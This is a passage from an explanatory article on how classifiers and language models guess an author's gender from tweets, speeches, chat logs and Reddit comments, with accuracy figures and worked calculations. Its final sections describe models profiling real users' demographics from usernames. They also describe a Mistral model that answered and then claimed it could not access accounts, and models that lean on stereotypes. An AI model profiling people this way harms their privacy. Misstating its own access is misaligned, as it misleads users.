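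The clusters also help explain why men mentioned more named entities. The highest rate, 3.78 per hundred words, was in the sports cluster, which was 89 percent male. Women in the sports, politics and technology clusters mentioned names about as often as the men there, and much more often than men overall. The average difference therefore seems to arise because more men had hobbies and jobs that involve many names, rather than because men have a general tendency to name things.

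Bamman and colleagues doubt that anyone can fully separate topic from style, so they do not conclude that topic explains everything. "Basketball", "bball" and "hoops" all refer to one sport, but each word also conveys something about the person who chose it. Their interpretation of the clusters is also limited because they chose the number of clusters, and a different number would have divided the Twitter users differently. They also inferred the age and ethnicity of a cluster's members from its typical words, with no independent information about either.

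Some people always ended up in clusters made up mostly of the other gender. The mostly female clusters contained 1,242 men, and the mostly male ones contained 1,052 women. To see whether anything else set these people apart, Bamman and colleagues looked at their friends.

### Friends of the same gender

In this dataset, two people counted as friends if they had exchanged messages in the way described earlier. Of these friendships, 63 percent were between people of the same gender. Since 56 percent of the authors were men, the figure would have been about 51 percent if friendships had formed without regard to gender.

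Bamman and colleagues trained a classifier on the same 10,000 words to measure how typical each author's writing was of their gender. It identified the gender of 88 percent of authors correctly, compared with a baseline of 56 percent. It also estimated the probability that each author was a woman or a man. Women whom it rated as very likely to be women wrote much like the other women in the dataset.

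The researchers compared these probabilities with the share of each author's friends who were the same gender as the author. The correlation was 0.38 for women and 0.33 for men, on a scale where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one. When they measured gendered writing by the use of gender markers instead, the correlations were 0.34 for women and 0.45 for men. The next table shows the pattern for the tenth of authors whose writing was most typical of their gender and the tenth whose writing was least typical.

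| | Most typical tenth | Average | Least typical tenth |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Women: share of friends who were women | 77% | 58% | 40% |
| Men: share of friends who were men | 78% | 67% | 49% |

Women whose writing least resembled other women's had mostly male friends. The relationship is clear, but a correlation of 0.38 means that differences in one measure account for only about 14 percent of the variation in the other.

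Bamman and colleagues suggest that people adapt their language to their audience, which sociolinguists call accommodation. This would fit the case of the Dutch boy whom most players took for a girl. Herring and Paolillo mention a similar pattern on academic mailing lists in the 1990s, where both women and men tended to write in a style associated with whichever gender made up most of the list's members.

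The correlation does not prove that friends cause the difference. People who love hockey may use its vocabulary and make friends with other fans, who are mostly men, without adapting their language to anyone. Labelling errors could also create part of the pattern. If the researchers recorded a woman as a man because of her first name, she would appear to be a man who wrote like a woman and had many female friends. Most names in the dataset were unambiguous, so such errors probably explain at most a small part of the result.

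A person's writing and the genders of their friends carry much of the same information about the person's own gender. When Bamman and colleagues added friends' genders to the classifier, accuracy improved only if the classifier had very little text. With 1,000 words per author, the extra information made no visible difference.

Tweets addressed to a person can reveal more about their gender than the person's own tweets. For *Writer Profiling Without the Writer's Text*, Jurgens, Tsvetkov and Jurafsky found Twitter users who had mentioned their gender or a role such as "father" in their profiles, then tried to predict each person's gender from three sets of tweets. Their program scored 70.4 out of 100 using the person's own tweets, 71.6 using tweets by the person's friends, and 77.6 using tweets addressed to the person. The score gives equal weight to performance on women and men. Accommodation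 may contribute to the higher score for tweets addressed to the person, but another, simpler reason is that people state their friends' gender when they call them "bro" or "ladies".

### Newer tweets and other platforms

The tweets Bamman and colleagues studied date from 2011, and both Twitter and its users have changed since. In a more recent study, *Feminist voices, partisan networks*, Larrondo-Ureta, Peña-Fernández and colleagues (2026) examined 122,972 tweets that 620 members of the European Parliament posted in 2022. They machine-translated the tweets into English and used programs to classify each one by type, subject and tone.

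Women still mentioned feminism, equality or LGBTQ+ issues more often than men did, in 8.6 percent of their tweets compared with 4.0 percent. They also posted more promotional messages, such as event announcements, while men posted more opinion and news. Men's references centered on Ukraine, Russia and Putin, and women's covered a wider range of subjects. Russia had invaded Ukraine that February, so the figures for men partly reflect an exceptional year.

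The researchers measured each association with Cramér's V, which runs from 0 for no association to 1 for a perfect one. Gender's association with the type of tweet was 0.098, and its association with mentions of equality was 0.096. Knowing that a woman wrote a tweet therefore does little to help predict its content. More than nine in ten of women's tweets mentioned none of the equality terms.

Their figures on tone offer another test of whether topic explains the averages. The program classified 50.2 percent of women's tweets and 41.1 percent of men's as positive, a gap of 9.1 percentage points. Among tweets about equality, the figures were 51.8 and 45.5 percent, a gap of 6.3 points. Comparing tweets on the same broad subject narrowed the gap by about a third. The comparison is rough because the program found these tweets by keyword and could not distinguish support for feminism from criticism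 of it, and because machine translation can distort tone.

Larrondo-Ureta and colleagues measured how much members of the parliament interacted with people like themselves, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 means interacting only within one's own group. The score was 0.468 for political group, 0.195 for country and only 0.033 for gender. On the same scale, the 63 percent in Bamman and colleagues' data would be roughly 0.25. Gender seems to matter much less in whom politicians talk to in public than it did in ordinary users' choice of friends.

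Liu, Wang and Zhao (2025), in *“Double Bind” with a twist*, studied a much smaller group, ten women and ten men who led well-known companies or were prominent in business. Both groups wrote warmly, with many words for helping, thanking and celebrating. Some differences were familiar, with the women using more possessive pronouns such as "our" and "my", and the men more numbers, names and negatives. But the women also used more singular articles and prepositions, which earlier research had associated with men.

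In a sample of twenty authors, one person can create a gender difference. Telecommunications was the topic that most distinguished the men, largely because "telegram" occurred 61 times in their tweets. One of the ten men was Pavel Durov, who founded the messaging service Telegram. The study shows how some business leaders present themselves, but it can't establish how women and men in business generally write.

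Data from other platforms can show which differences depend on culture. *Understanding gender and age differences in language use* (Pang, Guntuku and colleagues, 2025) compared 8,728 users of the Chinese service Weibo with 8,728 English-speaking users of Facebook. The posts date from 2014 or earlier. All the users had reported their own gender, and the two samples had the same mix of genders and age groups.

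On both Facebook and Weibo, women wrote more about family and used "I" more, while men wrote more about work and money. Other differences depended on the platform. Swearing correlated with being male at 0.146 on Facebook but only 0.040 on Weibo. Men used more words about sex than women did on Facebook, but women used more on Weibo. The researchers counted words with separate English and Chinese dictionaries, so differences between the word lists may explain some of these contrasts. Still, a list of gender markers from American Twitter would be a poor way to predict gender on Weibo.

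### How large the differences are

Park and colleagues calculated *d*, the gap between women's and men's averages in standard deviations, for each of their 1,281 topics, using posts by 52,401 Facebook users. The average gap was 0.12, ignoring which gender used the topic more. Only 250 topics exceeded 0.20, and five reached 0.5, which researchers conventionally call a moderate effect. The largest gap, 0.63, was for a topic that women used more, with words like "excited", "tomorrow" and "yay". The largest gap among topics that men used more was 0.47, for the topic about government and freedom. Park and colleagues report that most differences in the 2008 analysis of 14,000 texts were no larger than 0.20.

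The largest correlation with gender that Pang and colleagues found was 0.245, for words about the body on Weibo. Given the proportions of women and men in their sample, that corresponds to a *d* of about 0.53.

Measures that combine several kinds of word can show larger gender differences. *Sexual Dimorphism in Language, and the Gender Shift Hypothesis of Homosexuality* compared heterosexual women and men on a score for "analytical thinking", which a program calculates from eight kinds of grammatical word. Men scored higher (*d* = 0.68). Despite its name, the score measures word choice, so the result doesn't show that men reason better.

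The earlier formula Φ(*d*/2) turns these figures into the best accuracy that someone could achieve by guessing gender from a single measure.

| Measure | *d* | Best possible accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|
| Average Facebook topic (Park and colleagues) | 0.12 | 52% |
| Words about the body, Weibo (Pang and colleagues) | 0.53 | 60% |
| Largest Facebook topic (Park and colleagues) | 0.63 | 62% |
| "Analytical thinking" score | 0.68 | 63% |

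None of these comes close to the 88 percent accuracy that Bamman and colleagues' classifier achieved by combining thousands of words. If *k* measures are independent and each has the same *d*, combining them gives a total of *d*√*k*. An accuracy of 88 percent requires a total of about 2.35, or about 380 independent measures with a *d* of 0.12. Real words are not independent, since someone who writes "yay" is also more likely to write "excited", so a classifier needs more of them. But an author with hundreds of tweets supplies many words, and small differences in their use can add up to a fairly reliable guess.

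## How a classifier turns tweets into a guess

Before language models, researchers usually combined many weak clues into one guess by having a program break an author's posts into small pieces, give each piece a weight and add up the weights. The arithmetic is simple enough to follow with a calculator.

### Splitting posts into features

The program first turns the posts into features, properties it can record as numbers. Burger and colleagues used single words, pairs of neighboring words, and every sequence of one to five characters. From the invented tweet "so cute!" their program would extract the words "so" and "cute", the pair "so cute", and character sequences such as "cut" and "ute!".

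Character sequences capture writing habits that a list of words would miss. For example, "haha", "hahaha" and "hahahaha" are three different words, but all contain "hah". Sequences also work in languages written without spaces between words, such as Chinese. The researchers therefore needed no language-specific rules, even though a third of the users in their training data wrote mainly in a language other than English.

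For each user, the program recorded a 1 for every feature that occurred anywhere in their tweets and a 0 for every one that did not. Counting how often each feature occurred instead made no appreciable difference to accuracy. After the researchers dropped features that fewer than three users shared, 13.4 million remained from the tweets alone.

### From weights to a probability

Logistic regression, the method that Bamman and colleagues used, gives each feature a weight. A positive weight counts toward "woman" and a negative one toward "man". The program adds the weights of the features an author used to a starting value, then converts the sum into a probability:

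*z* = *b* + *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*))

Here each *x* is the recorded value of a feature, each *w* is its weight, *b* is the starting value and *p* is the estimated probability that the author is a woman. A sum of 0 gives a probability of 50 percent, a sum of 2 gives 88 percent and a sum of −2 gives 12 percent. The classifier guesses "woman" when *p* is above 50 percent.

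During training, the program looks for the weights that give the correct labels the highest probabilities. For a rare word that only men used, as in the earlier example of overfitting, the fit keeps improving as the weight becomes more negative, so the weight could grow without limit. Regularization prevents this by adding a penalty for large weights. In a common version, the program minimizes

error on the training data + *λ*(*w*₁² + *w*₂² + … + *w*ₙ²)

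where *λ* sets the strength of the penalty. A few authors are then too little evidence for a large weight, but a word that thousands of women and few men used can still receive one. If *λ* is too high, the program ignores useful words, and if it is too low, the program overfits.

Bamman and colleagues divided their users into ten parts, trained the classifier on eight, used the ninth to choose the strength of the penalty and tested the result on the tenth. They did this ten times with different parts, and the accuracy averaged 88.0 percent, the figure mentioned earlier.

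### An example with two words

Burger and colleagues published the share of women among users with each of several features. Women made up 55 percent of all users, but 82.6 percent of those who had written "cute" and 31.7 percent of those who had written "Googl", the beginning of "Google" and "Googling".

The calculation is easiest with odds, the probability that the user is a woman divided by the probability that the user is a man.

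| | Odds of "woman" | Compared with the starting odds |
|---|---:|---:|
| Any user | 0.55 / 0.45 = 1.22 | |
| User who wrote "cute" | 0.826 / 0.174 = 4.75 | 3.88 times as high |
| User who wrote "Googl" | 0.317 / 0.683 = 0.46 | 0.38 times as high |

Multiplying the starting odds by both factors gives odds of 1.22 × 3.88 × 0.38 = 1.80, or a probability of 1.80 / 2.80, about 0.64. The classifier would guess "woman" with low confidence. Adding the logarithms of the three numbers (0.20, 1.36 and −0.97) gives a *z* of 0.59, which the formula above converts to the same probability.

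This shortcut is a simple form of Naive Bayes. It works out the effect of each feature separately and assumes that the features are independent within each gender. For example, it assumes that a woman who writes "cute" is as likely as other women to write "Googl", and likewise for men.

Features often overlap, and a classifier that assumes they are independent then counts the same evidence several times. "Love", "lov", "ove" and "i lov" were all among the strongest features in the study, with shares of women between 67 and 73 percent. A single "i love" contains all four. "Love" alone implies a 68 percent probability that the author is a woman, but multiplying the factors for all four raises it to 93 percent, even though the other three add almost no information.

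Logistic regression reduces this problem by fitting all the weights together, so that overlapping features split the weight between them. But it still only adds weights, and some words are more informative in combination. In the blogs analyzed in *Blog Data Showdown* (Sinshaw, He and colleagues, 2025), "my wife" strongly suggested a male author. A program that records only single words can't distinguish "my wife" from "my" and "wife" in separate sentences, which is one reason to include word pairs.

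People can also misinterpret the weights. In Burger and colleagues' data, "http" was a sign of a male author. When the researchers looked at some of the tweets, the reason seemed to be that women more often left "http" off their links, rather than that men posted more links. Only five of the 1,000 most informative features in the tweets pointed toward men. This may be partly because women in the dataset posted more, averaging 24.1 tweets to men's 20.1, and so had more chances to use any given feature.

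### What "92 percent accurate" measured

Burger and colleagues first compared several methods using single words from the tweets. Naive Bayes correctly guessed the gender of 67.0 percent of the users in the development set. A support vector machine, which looks for the boundary that leaves the widest gap between two groups, reached 71.8 percent but took over fifteen hours to train. Winnow, which goes through the training examples one by one and adjusts its weights after mistakes and narrow successes, reached 74.0 percent in less than seven minutes. The researchers chose Winnow and trained it on different parts of users' accounts.

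| Information given to the classifier | Accuracy, development set | Accuracy, test set |
|---|---:|---:|
| None (always guess "woman") | 54.9% | 54.3% |
| One tweet | 67.8% | 66.5% |
| Profile description | 71.2% | |
| All of the user's tweets | 75.5% | 74.5% |
| Screen name | 77.1% | |
| Tweets and screen name | 81.4% | |
| Tweets, screen name and description | 84.3% | |
| Full name | 89.1% | |
| All four | 92.0% | 91.8% |

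The study's best-known result is the 92 percent accuracy in the last row, most of which came from names. A classifier that had only the full name was right 89.1 percent of the time, and adding the tweets, screen name and description raised this by 2.9 points. A name like John predicts gender because of how parents name children, so the 92 percent is not good evidence that women and men write very differently.

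From the text of tweets alone, the classifier identified gender with 74.5 percent accuracy, about 20 points above the baseline, but it was still wrong for about one user in four. Even with only one randomly chosen tweet from each user, it beat the baseline by 12 points.

Names also increased overfitting. With all four kinds of information, accuracy fell from 98.6 percent on the training data to 92.0 percent on the development set, partly because some names and screen names belong to so few people that the program can effectively memorize them. With tweets alone, it fell only from 77.9 to 75.5 percent.

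Accuracy kept rising as the researchers added training users, so they tried using a classifier to generate more labels. They trained it on half the training data, had it label the other half, then trained a second classifier on both halves. The second was slightly less accurate than the first, at 90.9 percent compared with 91.1, apparently because errors in the guessed labels outweighed any benefit from the extra users.

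### How human readers compared

Burger and colleagues also had people guess, using Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where anonymous workers do small tasks for pay. For each guess, a worker read all of one user's collected tweets and chose "male" or "female". Five workers judged each of the 18,380 users in the development set, and 794 workers took part in total.

| Who guessed | Accuracy |
|---|---:|
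| Always "woman" | 54.9% |
| All individual answers | 60.4% |
| Average worker | 68.7% |
| Majority vote of five workers | 65.7% |
| Vote giving more weight to reliable workers | 67.3% |
| Classifier, tweets only | 75.5% |

Accuracy averaged across workers was higher than accuracy averaged across all answers because the workers who gave the most answers tended to be less accurate. Of the 130 workers who judged at least 100 users, fewer than 5 percent were more accurate than the classifier.

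The comparison probably understates how well people can guess an author's gender. Some workers may have clicked through quickly to earn more. The researchers also used every user in the development set. If its mix of languages resembled that of the training data, about a third of these users wrote mainly in languages other than English, which many workers may not have been able to read. The classifier, by contrast, was trained on almost 147,000 labelled users. It outperformed casual paid readers, but it might not outperform careful ones who knew the language.

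### The PAN competitions

Methods are hard to compare when every research team uses different users and labels. PAN's yearly competitions offered a common test. In 2017, 2018 and 2019, teams received about 100 tweets per author, with equal numbers of women and men, and wrote programs to predict each author's gender. They then ran the programs on authors whose labels they had not seen.

*N-GrAM* (Basile, Dwyer and colleagues, 2017) describes the program that won in 2017, a support vector machine that used single words, word pairs and sequences of three to five characters. It ignored any term that only one author had used and gave more weight to terms that were rare across authors. It identified gender correctly for 82.3 percent of the English-speaking authors and averaged 82.5 percent over English, Spanish, Portuguese and Arabic. According to PAN, a simple comparison program that used only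 the 1,000 most frequent words scored 70.8 percent in English.

Basile and colleagues tried to improve on this design and mostly failed. Adding parts of speech lowered accuracy slightly, adding emojis as separate features did not help, and adding an earlier year's tweets made the results worse. They suspected that many features that were useful on this dataset, such as the hashtag "#iconnecthearts" or the name "cruz", would be less useful on others.

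In another experiment, they used word counts from Bamman and colleagues' dataset to label each word "male" or "female", depending on which gender had used it more. They then guessed each PAN author's gender by which kind of word the author had used more often. This rule was right for 71.2 percent of English-speaking authors, even though the counts came from other people's tweets and every word counted equally. Learning weights from the competition's own data raised accuracy by about 11 percentage points.

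The next year, PAN's *Author Profiling 2018* (2018) added ten images per author to the tweets. The 2019 contest included bots (automated accounts). Rangel and Rosso (2019) report in *Overview of the 7th Author Profiling Task at PAN 2019* that Juan Pizarro won with another support vector machine based on words and character sequences. A team using similar features with logistic regression had the highest gender score in English.

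| Year | Overall winner | Winner's gender score, English | Best text-only gender score, English |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| 2017 | Basile and colleagues | 82.3% | 82.3% |
| 2018 | Takahashi and colleagues | 85.8% (with images) | 82.2% |
| 2019 | Pizarro | 83.6% | 84.3% |

The small rise in 2019 may not be real progress. In the results table of PAN's *Bots and Gender Profiling 2019* (2019), random guessing scored 37 percent for gender in English, but guessing between women and men should score about 50 percent. The gender score therefore seems to have covered all accounts and counted a bot correctly identified as a bot as a right answer. If so, it does not measure how well the programs distinguished women from men.

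### What neural models added

The methods described so far treat every word as unrelated to every other, so a weight learned for "mom" does not apply to "mum". Neural networks, which pass information through layers of adjustable connections, usually start from word embeddings. An embedding represents a word as a list of numbers learned from a large amount of unlabelled text, and words used in similar contexts get similar lists. What a classifier learns about "mom" then partly carries over to "mum".

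Embeddings can help when there are few labelled authors. *Does putting your emotions into words make you feel better?* (2018) used only 1,744 labelled Twitter users, whose genders researchers took from Google Plus profiles and checked by hand. They represented each user's tweets with embeddings learned from two billion tweets. Their classifier was right 86.4 percent of the time, better than Naive Bayes or a support vector machine on the same users. Always guessing "man" would have been right 62 percent of the time.

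Neural models did not have a clear advantage in the PAN competitions. Takahashi, Tahara and colleagues (2018), in *Text and Image Synergy with Feature Cross Technique for Gender Identification*, noted that traditional methods had done better in previous years. Their own neural network won in 2018 because it used images as well as text. From English text alone it scored 79.7 percent, below the 82.2 percent of the best text-only program. It scored 81.6 percent from images alone and a winning 85.8 percent from both together.

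In 2019 the highest-ranked neural system came eleventh. The ranking slightly understates what these models could do, because it combined results in English and Spanish. One team entered only in English and used BERT, a neural network that represents each word according to the words around it. Its gender score of 83.6 percent matched the overall winner's.

In *Gender prediction using limited Twitter Data*, Burghoorn, de Boer and Raaijmakers (2020) tested a Dutch version of BERT on 720 Twitter users. With 200 tweets per person, the model had an F1 score of 0.83. F1 combines missed cases and false alarms, and is close to accuracy when the groups are the same size. Earlier researchers got nearly the same score from the same collection with traditional methods, but they used more tweets per person.

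More recent results also vary. Sinshaw and colleagues compared methods on about 3,200 blog posts and got 78.0 percent accuracy with a support vector machine and about 75 percent with neural models, including one based on RoBERTa, an improved version of BERT. *A Computational Framework for Interpretable Text-Based Personality Assessment from Social Media* (2025) reports 89.9 percent from logistic regression on short word sequences. Basile and colleagues had expected neural networks to outperform simpler methods when given more training data, but most of these datasets contained at most a few thousand authors, and at that size adding up word weights remained competitive. The language models behind chatbots, which can guess gender without any labelled examples, came later.

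### Why more text helps

A single tweet may contain no gender markers at all, or only one that happens to be untypical of its author. Over many tweets, such accidents tend to cancel out, and an author's usual habits become clearer. Accuracy is higher in studies with more text per author:

| Study | Text per author | Baseline | Text-only accuracy |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Burger and colleagues | 1 tweet | 54% | 66.5% |
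| Burger and colleagues | 22 tweets on average | 54% | 74.5% |
| Basile and colleagues, English | about 100 tweets | 50% | 82.3% |
| Bamman and colleagues | over 600 tweets on average | 56% | 88.0% |

These studies differ in more than the amount of text. Bamman and colleagues included only Americans who wrote in English and regularly talked to friends, while Burger and colleagues' users wrote in many languages. But accuracy also rises with more text within a single study. When Bamman and colleagues limited how many of each author's words the classifier could use, accuracy was still improving at 1,000 words.

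Burghoorn and colleagues varied the number of tweets per person for the same Dutch users. The F1 score was 0.72 with 20 tweets, 0.74 with 50, 0.82 with 100 and 0.83 with 200. Each test group had only 72 people and the scores varied considerably between groups, so the jump between 50 and 100 tweets may be partly due to chance. The researchers also trained a separate model for each amount, so the models with fewer tweets per person had less training data.

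These gains are much smaller than they would be if every tweet supplied new evidence. Combining *k* independent measures multiplies the gap between women and men, in standard deviations, by √*k*. If 20 tweets give 72 percent accuracy, 200 independent tweets should give about 97 percent, but the observed figure is 83. *Inferring gender of a Twitter user using celebrities it follows* (2014) found a similar slowdown, with accuracy rising from 77.95 percent with a user's last 200 tweets to 80.43 percent with the last 1,000.

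Adding more of a person's tweets doesn't always improve the guess, partly because people repeat themselves. Someone who tweets about football today will probably do so again tomorrow, and the hundredth football tweet adds little information to the first ten. Also, some people consistently write more like the other gender's average, so more text makes the classifier more confident in the wrong answer.

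### When one group is much smaller

PAN used equal numbers of women and men, but real groups of authors are often unbalanced. Suppose a classifier correctly labels 75 percent of women and 75 percent of men, and a group of 1,000 authors includes 100 women. The classifier would correctly label 75 of the women and mislabel 225 of the 900 men as women. Only 75 of the 300 authors it labels as women, or one in four, would be women.

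In general, if women make up a share *π* of the authors and the classifier has the same accuracy *a* for both genders, the share of "woman" guesses that are correct is

*πa* / (*πa* + (1 − *π*)(1 − *a*))

| Women among the authors | "Woman" guesses correct, 75% accuracy | "Woman" guesses correct, 90% accuracy |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 50% | 75% | 90% |
| 30% | 56% | 79% |
| 10% | 25% | 50% |

Even an accurate classifier can make many wrong "woman" guesses when women are a small share of the group. *A Computational Framework for Interpretable Text-Based Personality Assessment from Social Media* describes a classifier that misclassified 8.1 percent of the men and 14.4 percent of the women among about 3,000 Reddit users. At those error rates, only about 54 percent of its "woman" guesses would be correct in a group that was 10 percent female.

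The proportions of women and men among users also affect what the same words imply. In the earlier example, "cute" and "Googl" together gave a 64 percent probability that the author was a woman, but this assumed that women made up 55 percent of users. *TBCOV* (2021), a collection of two billion tweets about Covid-19, cites a figure of about 30 percent for women's share of Twitter's daily users. With that share, the same two words give a probability of 39 percent, and the guess changes to "man". If women made up 10 percent of users, the probability would be 14 percent.

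A researcher who knows the true proportions can correct for this by changing the starting value *b*, but the classifier will then miss more of the women. If the scores follow bell curves, as in the earlier invented example, and the classifier was 75 percent accurate for each gender before the correction, it would afterward label only about 27 of the 1,000 authors as women. About 17 of those 27 guesses would be right, a much better rate than one in four, but the classifier would miss 83 of the 100 women. Its overall accuracy would be just under 91 percent, compared with 90 percent for always guessing "man".

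## Language models that guess gender

Researchers had to train the classifiers described so far on authors labelled by gender. A general-purpose language model can guess an author's gender without this step. Anyone can paste in a few posts, ask whether a woman or a man wrote them, and get an answer within seconds. If the model can browse the web, a username may be enough.

### Asking instead of training

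In the text used to train a language model, many people mention being a mother or a husband, and some make claims or jokes about how women and men talk. The model can therefore learn associations between wording and gender, including stereotypes, even though nobody set out to teach it to guess gender. It answers a question about an author's gender by continuing the text, as it does with any other prompt. *Web-Browsing LLMs Can Access Social Media Profiles and Infer User Demographics* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues, 2025) used a prompt that listed the possible answers and then stopped partway through a sentence about the user's gender. The next word the model produced was its guess.

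*Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) was an early demonstration that a language model could infer traits such as location, income and education in a single pass through a Reddit user's comments. Earlier privacy research had concentrated on whether language models would repeat personal details from their training data. Staab and colleagues studied what a model could infer from text it had never processed before.

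*Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs* (Yan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) includes an example in which a model infers the gender of a Reddit user who had gone canoeing with "my buddies" and described the group as "city boys". The prompt presents the task as a guessing game and requests step-by-step reasoning. The model's response treated both phrases as signs of a male author. It also identified the author as a canoe club's treasurer, a role it said people often expect a man to hold, but it described "we" and "us" as less masculine. "City boys" comes close to stating the author's gender, whereas the remark about treasurers is a stereotype. The explanation is easier to follow than a list of word weights, but it is also generated by the model and may not describe what determined the guess.

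### When a username is enough

Alizadeh and colleagues gave models only the username of an account on X and asked for the owner's gender, age, socioeconomic status and political orientation. They tested OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, and Llama-3-8B-Web, a small open model. All three looked up the accounts and never refused. A model from Mistral also answered, mostly wrongly, but when the researchers asked it to explain a choice, it replied that it could not access individual accounts. A confident answer therefore does not prove that a model has read the account.

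For their first test, the researchers created 48 accounts, one for every combination of two genders, four age groups, two political orientations and three socioeconomic levels. GPT-4o wrote 30 tweets for each account, along with a bio and a profile picture, though some accounts displayed only the bio or only the picture. Research assistants posted the tweets over 15 days. The accounts stayed private until the researchers made them public for 24 hours to run the test. X suspended 21, mostly after they became public, which left 27.

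GPT-4o and o3 each correctly identified the gender of 93 percent of the accounts, while Llama-3-8B-Web identified 41 percent. The Llama model labelled no account as female, so its score reflects the share of male accounts. The published gender scores fit a sample of 29 accounts better than one of 27, perhaps because the researchers also tested the models on Elon Musk's account and one of their own. The sample is too small for precise conclusions. If 93 percent means 27 correct guesses out of 29, the true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 78 to 98 percent.

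Alizadeh and colleagues describe these results as a lower bound, since the accounts were new, had few posts and had no network of friends. For gender, though, the test was probably easier than it would be with real users. GPT-4o had written the tweets itself, and the researchers had told it to make them reflect each character's gender. Some of the tweets reveal it. One older female character wrote that "Grandma" was her greatest title, and a male character reminisced about meeting his wife in college.

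The models also made predictions for the suspended accounts, where a visitor could see only a name and a profile picture. Their accuracy on gender did not differ significantly from their accuracy on the other accounts, though with so few accounts the study could have missed a moderate difference. All three models did better when an account had a profile picture, and Alizadeh and colleagues conclude that the models relied mainly on first and last names. This fits the results of Burger and colleagues, whose classifier did much better with names than with tweets. Much of a model's accuracy when it is given a username therefore does not come from the person's writing.

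The second test used real people. In June 2018, another team had surveyed Twitter users through Prolific, a site that recruits paid study participants, and asked for their gender and account names. Of the 1,901 participants with valid accounts, 55 percent were women, and 43 percent lived in Britain. Alizadeh and colleagues could still reach 1,384 of the accounts. They tried three wordings of the prompt and identified each account either by its username or by a link to its profile. The table shows the accuracy of the gender predictions.

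| Wording of the question | GPT-4o, username | GPT-4o, link | o3, username | o3, link |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Unfinished sentence for the model to complete | 78% | 65% | 79% | 72% |
| Question with a description of the chatbot's role | 77% | 60% | 74% | 68% |
| Plain question | 76% | 73% | 59% | 60% |

The best scores are well above the baseline of roughly 55 percent, but below the 93 percent on the invented accounts. Accuracy also depends heavily on the prompt. A username and a profile link lead to the same name, picture and tweets, yet replacing one with the other lowered GPT-4o's accuracy by 13 points in the first row. With its best prompt, o3 was clearly more accurate about men than about women, while GPT-4o showed no notable difference.

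### Guesses from text alone

Tests without names or pictures give a better idea of what a model can infer from writing. Yang, Han and Baldwin (2025), in *Gender and Political Bias in Large Language Models*, gave five models speeches from debates in the European Parliament and asked whether a man or a woman was speaking. They took the gender labels mainly from the pronouns in each member's Wikipedia article. Men gave 59 percent of the 1,548 test speeches, so always guessing "man" would give a baseline accuracy of 59 percent.

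Yang and colleagues published each model's accuracy and its F1 score for each gender, which together give the number of women and men each model correctly identified. The F1 score for women equals 2*T*/(2*T* + *E*), where *T* is the number of women correctly identified and *E* is the total number of errors, calculated from the accuracy. Gemini's published scores are slightly inconsistent, so its last two figures are approximate.

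| Model | Accuracy | Women identified correctly | Men identified correctly |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 60.0% | 29% | 82% |
| Mistral Large | 63.6% | 36% | 83% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 65.2% | 46% | 77% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 64.3% | 68% | 62% |
| GPT-4o | 61.0% | 71% | 54% |

The most accurate model beat the baseline by only about 6 points. Yang and colleagues think the speaker's gender is hard to guess from political speeches because they are formal, seldom contain explicit signs of gender, and often use irony and indirect criticism. The models also based each guess on a single speech.

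They conclude that language models tend to mistake women for men. That is true of the first three models in the table, especially LLaMA-3.2-3B, which misidentified 71 percent of the women and 18 percent of the men. But Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o correctly identified a larger share of the women than of the men. GPT-4o guessed "woman" for about 56 percent of the speeches, although women gave only 41 percent of them.

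GPT-4o's low accuracy partly reflects this tendency. Yang and colleagues also asked for a confidence rating with every guess, which allowed them to rank the speeches from most to least likely to be a woman's. For a randomly chosen woman and man, GPT-4o ranked the woman higher 66 percent of the time, the best result of the five models. However, its guesses started from the wrong share of women for this parliament. If the scores follow bell curves, correcting that share would raise its accuracy from 61 to about 64 percent, but it would then recognize only about 37 percent of the women, the same problem described earlier for classifiers.

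Models have done better with longer and more personal texts. Zaman and Garimella (2026), in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, collected the complete ChatGPT histories of 1,057 volunteers in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. They used a program to remove messages in which people stated their gender, age, family role, religion or ethnicity. Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, then guessed each person's gender from the remaining messages with an F1 score of 0.76, averaged over women and men in proportion to their numbers.

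Accuracy was well below that average for women, half of whom the model misclassified as men. According to Zaman and Garimella, it tended to treat technical content as a sign of a male author, so it was likely to misclassify a woman who asked for help with programming. The first 5 percent of a person's history contained most of the information about gender, so, as with tweets, adding more messages soon brought little improvement.

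The highest accuracy from text alone comes from a study of Reddit. Khan, He and colleagues (2026, *GraphProfiler*) collected 93,591 comments by 208 users who had declared their sex in a tag beside their username. They removed comments in which users directly stated their age or sex, then asked GPT-4o to infer both from the rest. GPT-4o identified sex correctly for 93.8 percent of the users. The researchers do not report a baseline for sex, so it is unclear how large an improvement this is.

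Seven of the histories were too long for GPT-4o to process at once. The 93.8 percent is 195 of 208 users, which suggests that Khan and colleagues counted these seven as errors. If so, the model was right about 97 percent of the users whose comments it could process.

Khan and colleagues also built a second GPT-4o system, which turns a user's comments into a network of linked facts and then cites the comments behind each guess. It handled all 208 users but was less accurate, at 88.5 percent for sex. For a typical guess about sex, it cited only about 3 percent of the person's comments. For 30 users the system had guessed correctly, the researchers deleted the cited comments and ran it again. It still got 73 percent of its guesses about age and sex right, compared with 88 percent when they deleted the same number of comments at random. Deleting the cited comments therefore lowered accuracy,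 but the remaining comments often contained enough clues for a correct guess.

These studies used different writers, labels and models, so the rise from about 60 percent to more than 90 does not measure the effect of text length alone. Comparing these results with the earlier Twitter figures also cannot show whether language models are better than trained classifiers, because that would require testing both on the same writers.

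### Guesses without evidence

When a text contains almost no information about gender, any guess has to come from the model's prior assumptions. *DAIQ* (Panda, Patel and colleagues, 2025) examined those assumptions by asking 18 models to infer the gender, race, income, location and education of whoever had asked each of 212 everyday questions, such as "How do I improve my credit score?" and "What should I know before going on a cruise?" The questions came from a test collection and had no real askers to check the guesses against, so the study measures how often models guess and which answers they tend to give, but not their accuracy.

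Three of the models gave these answers about gender:

| Model | "Male" | "Female" | No guess |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 157 | 53 | 2 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 105 | 64 | 43 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 57 | 82 | 73 |

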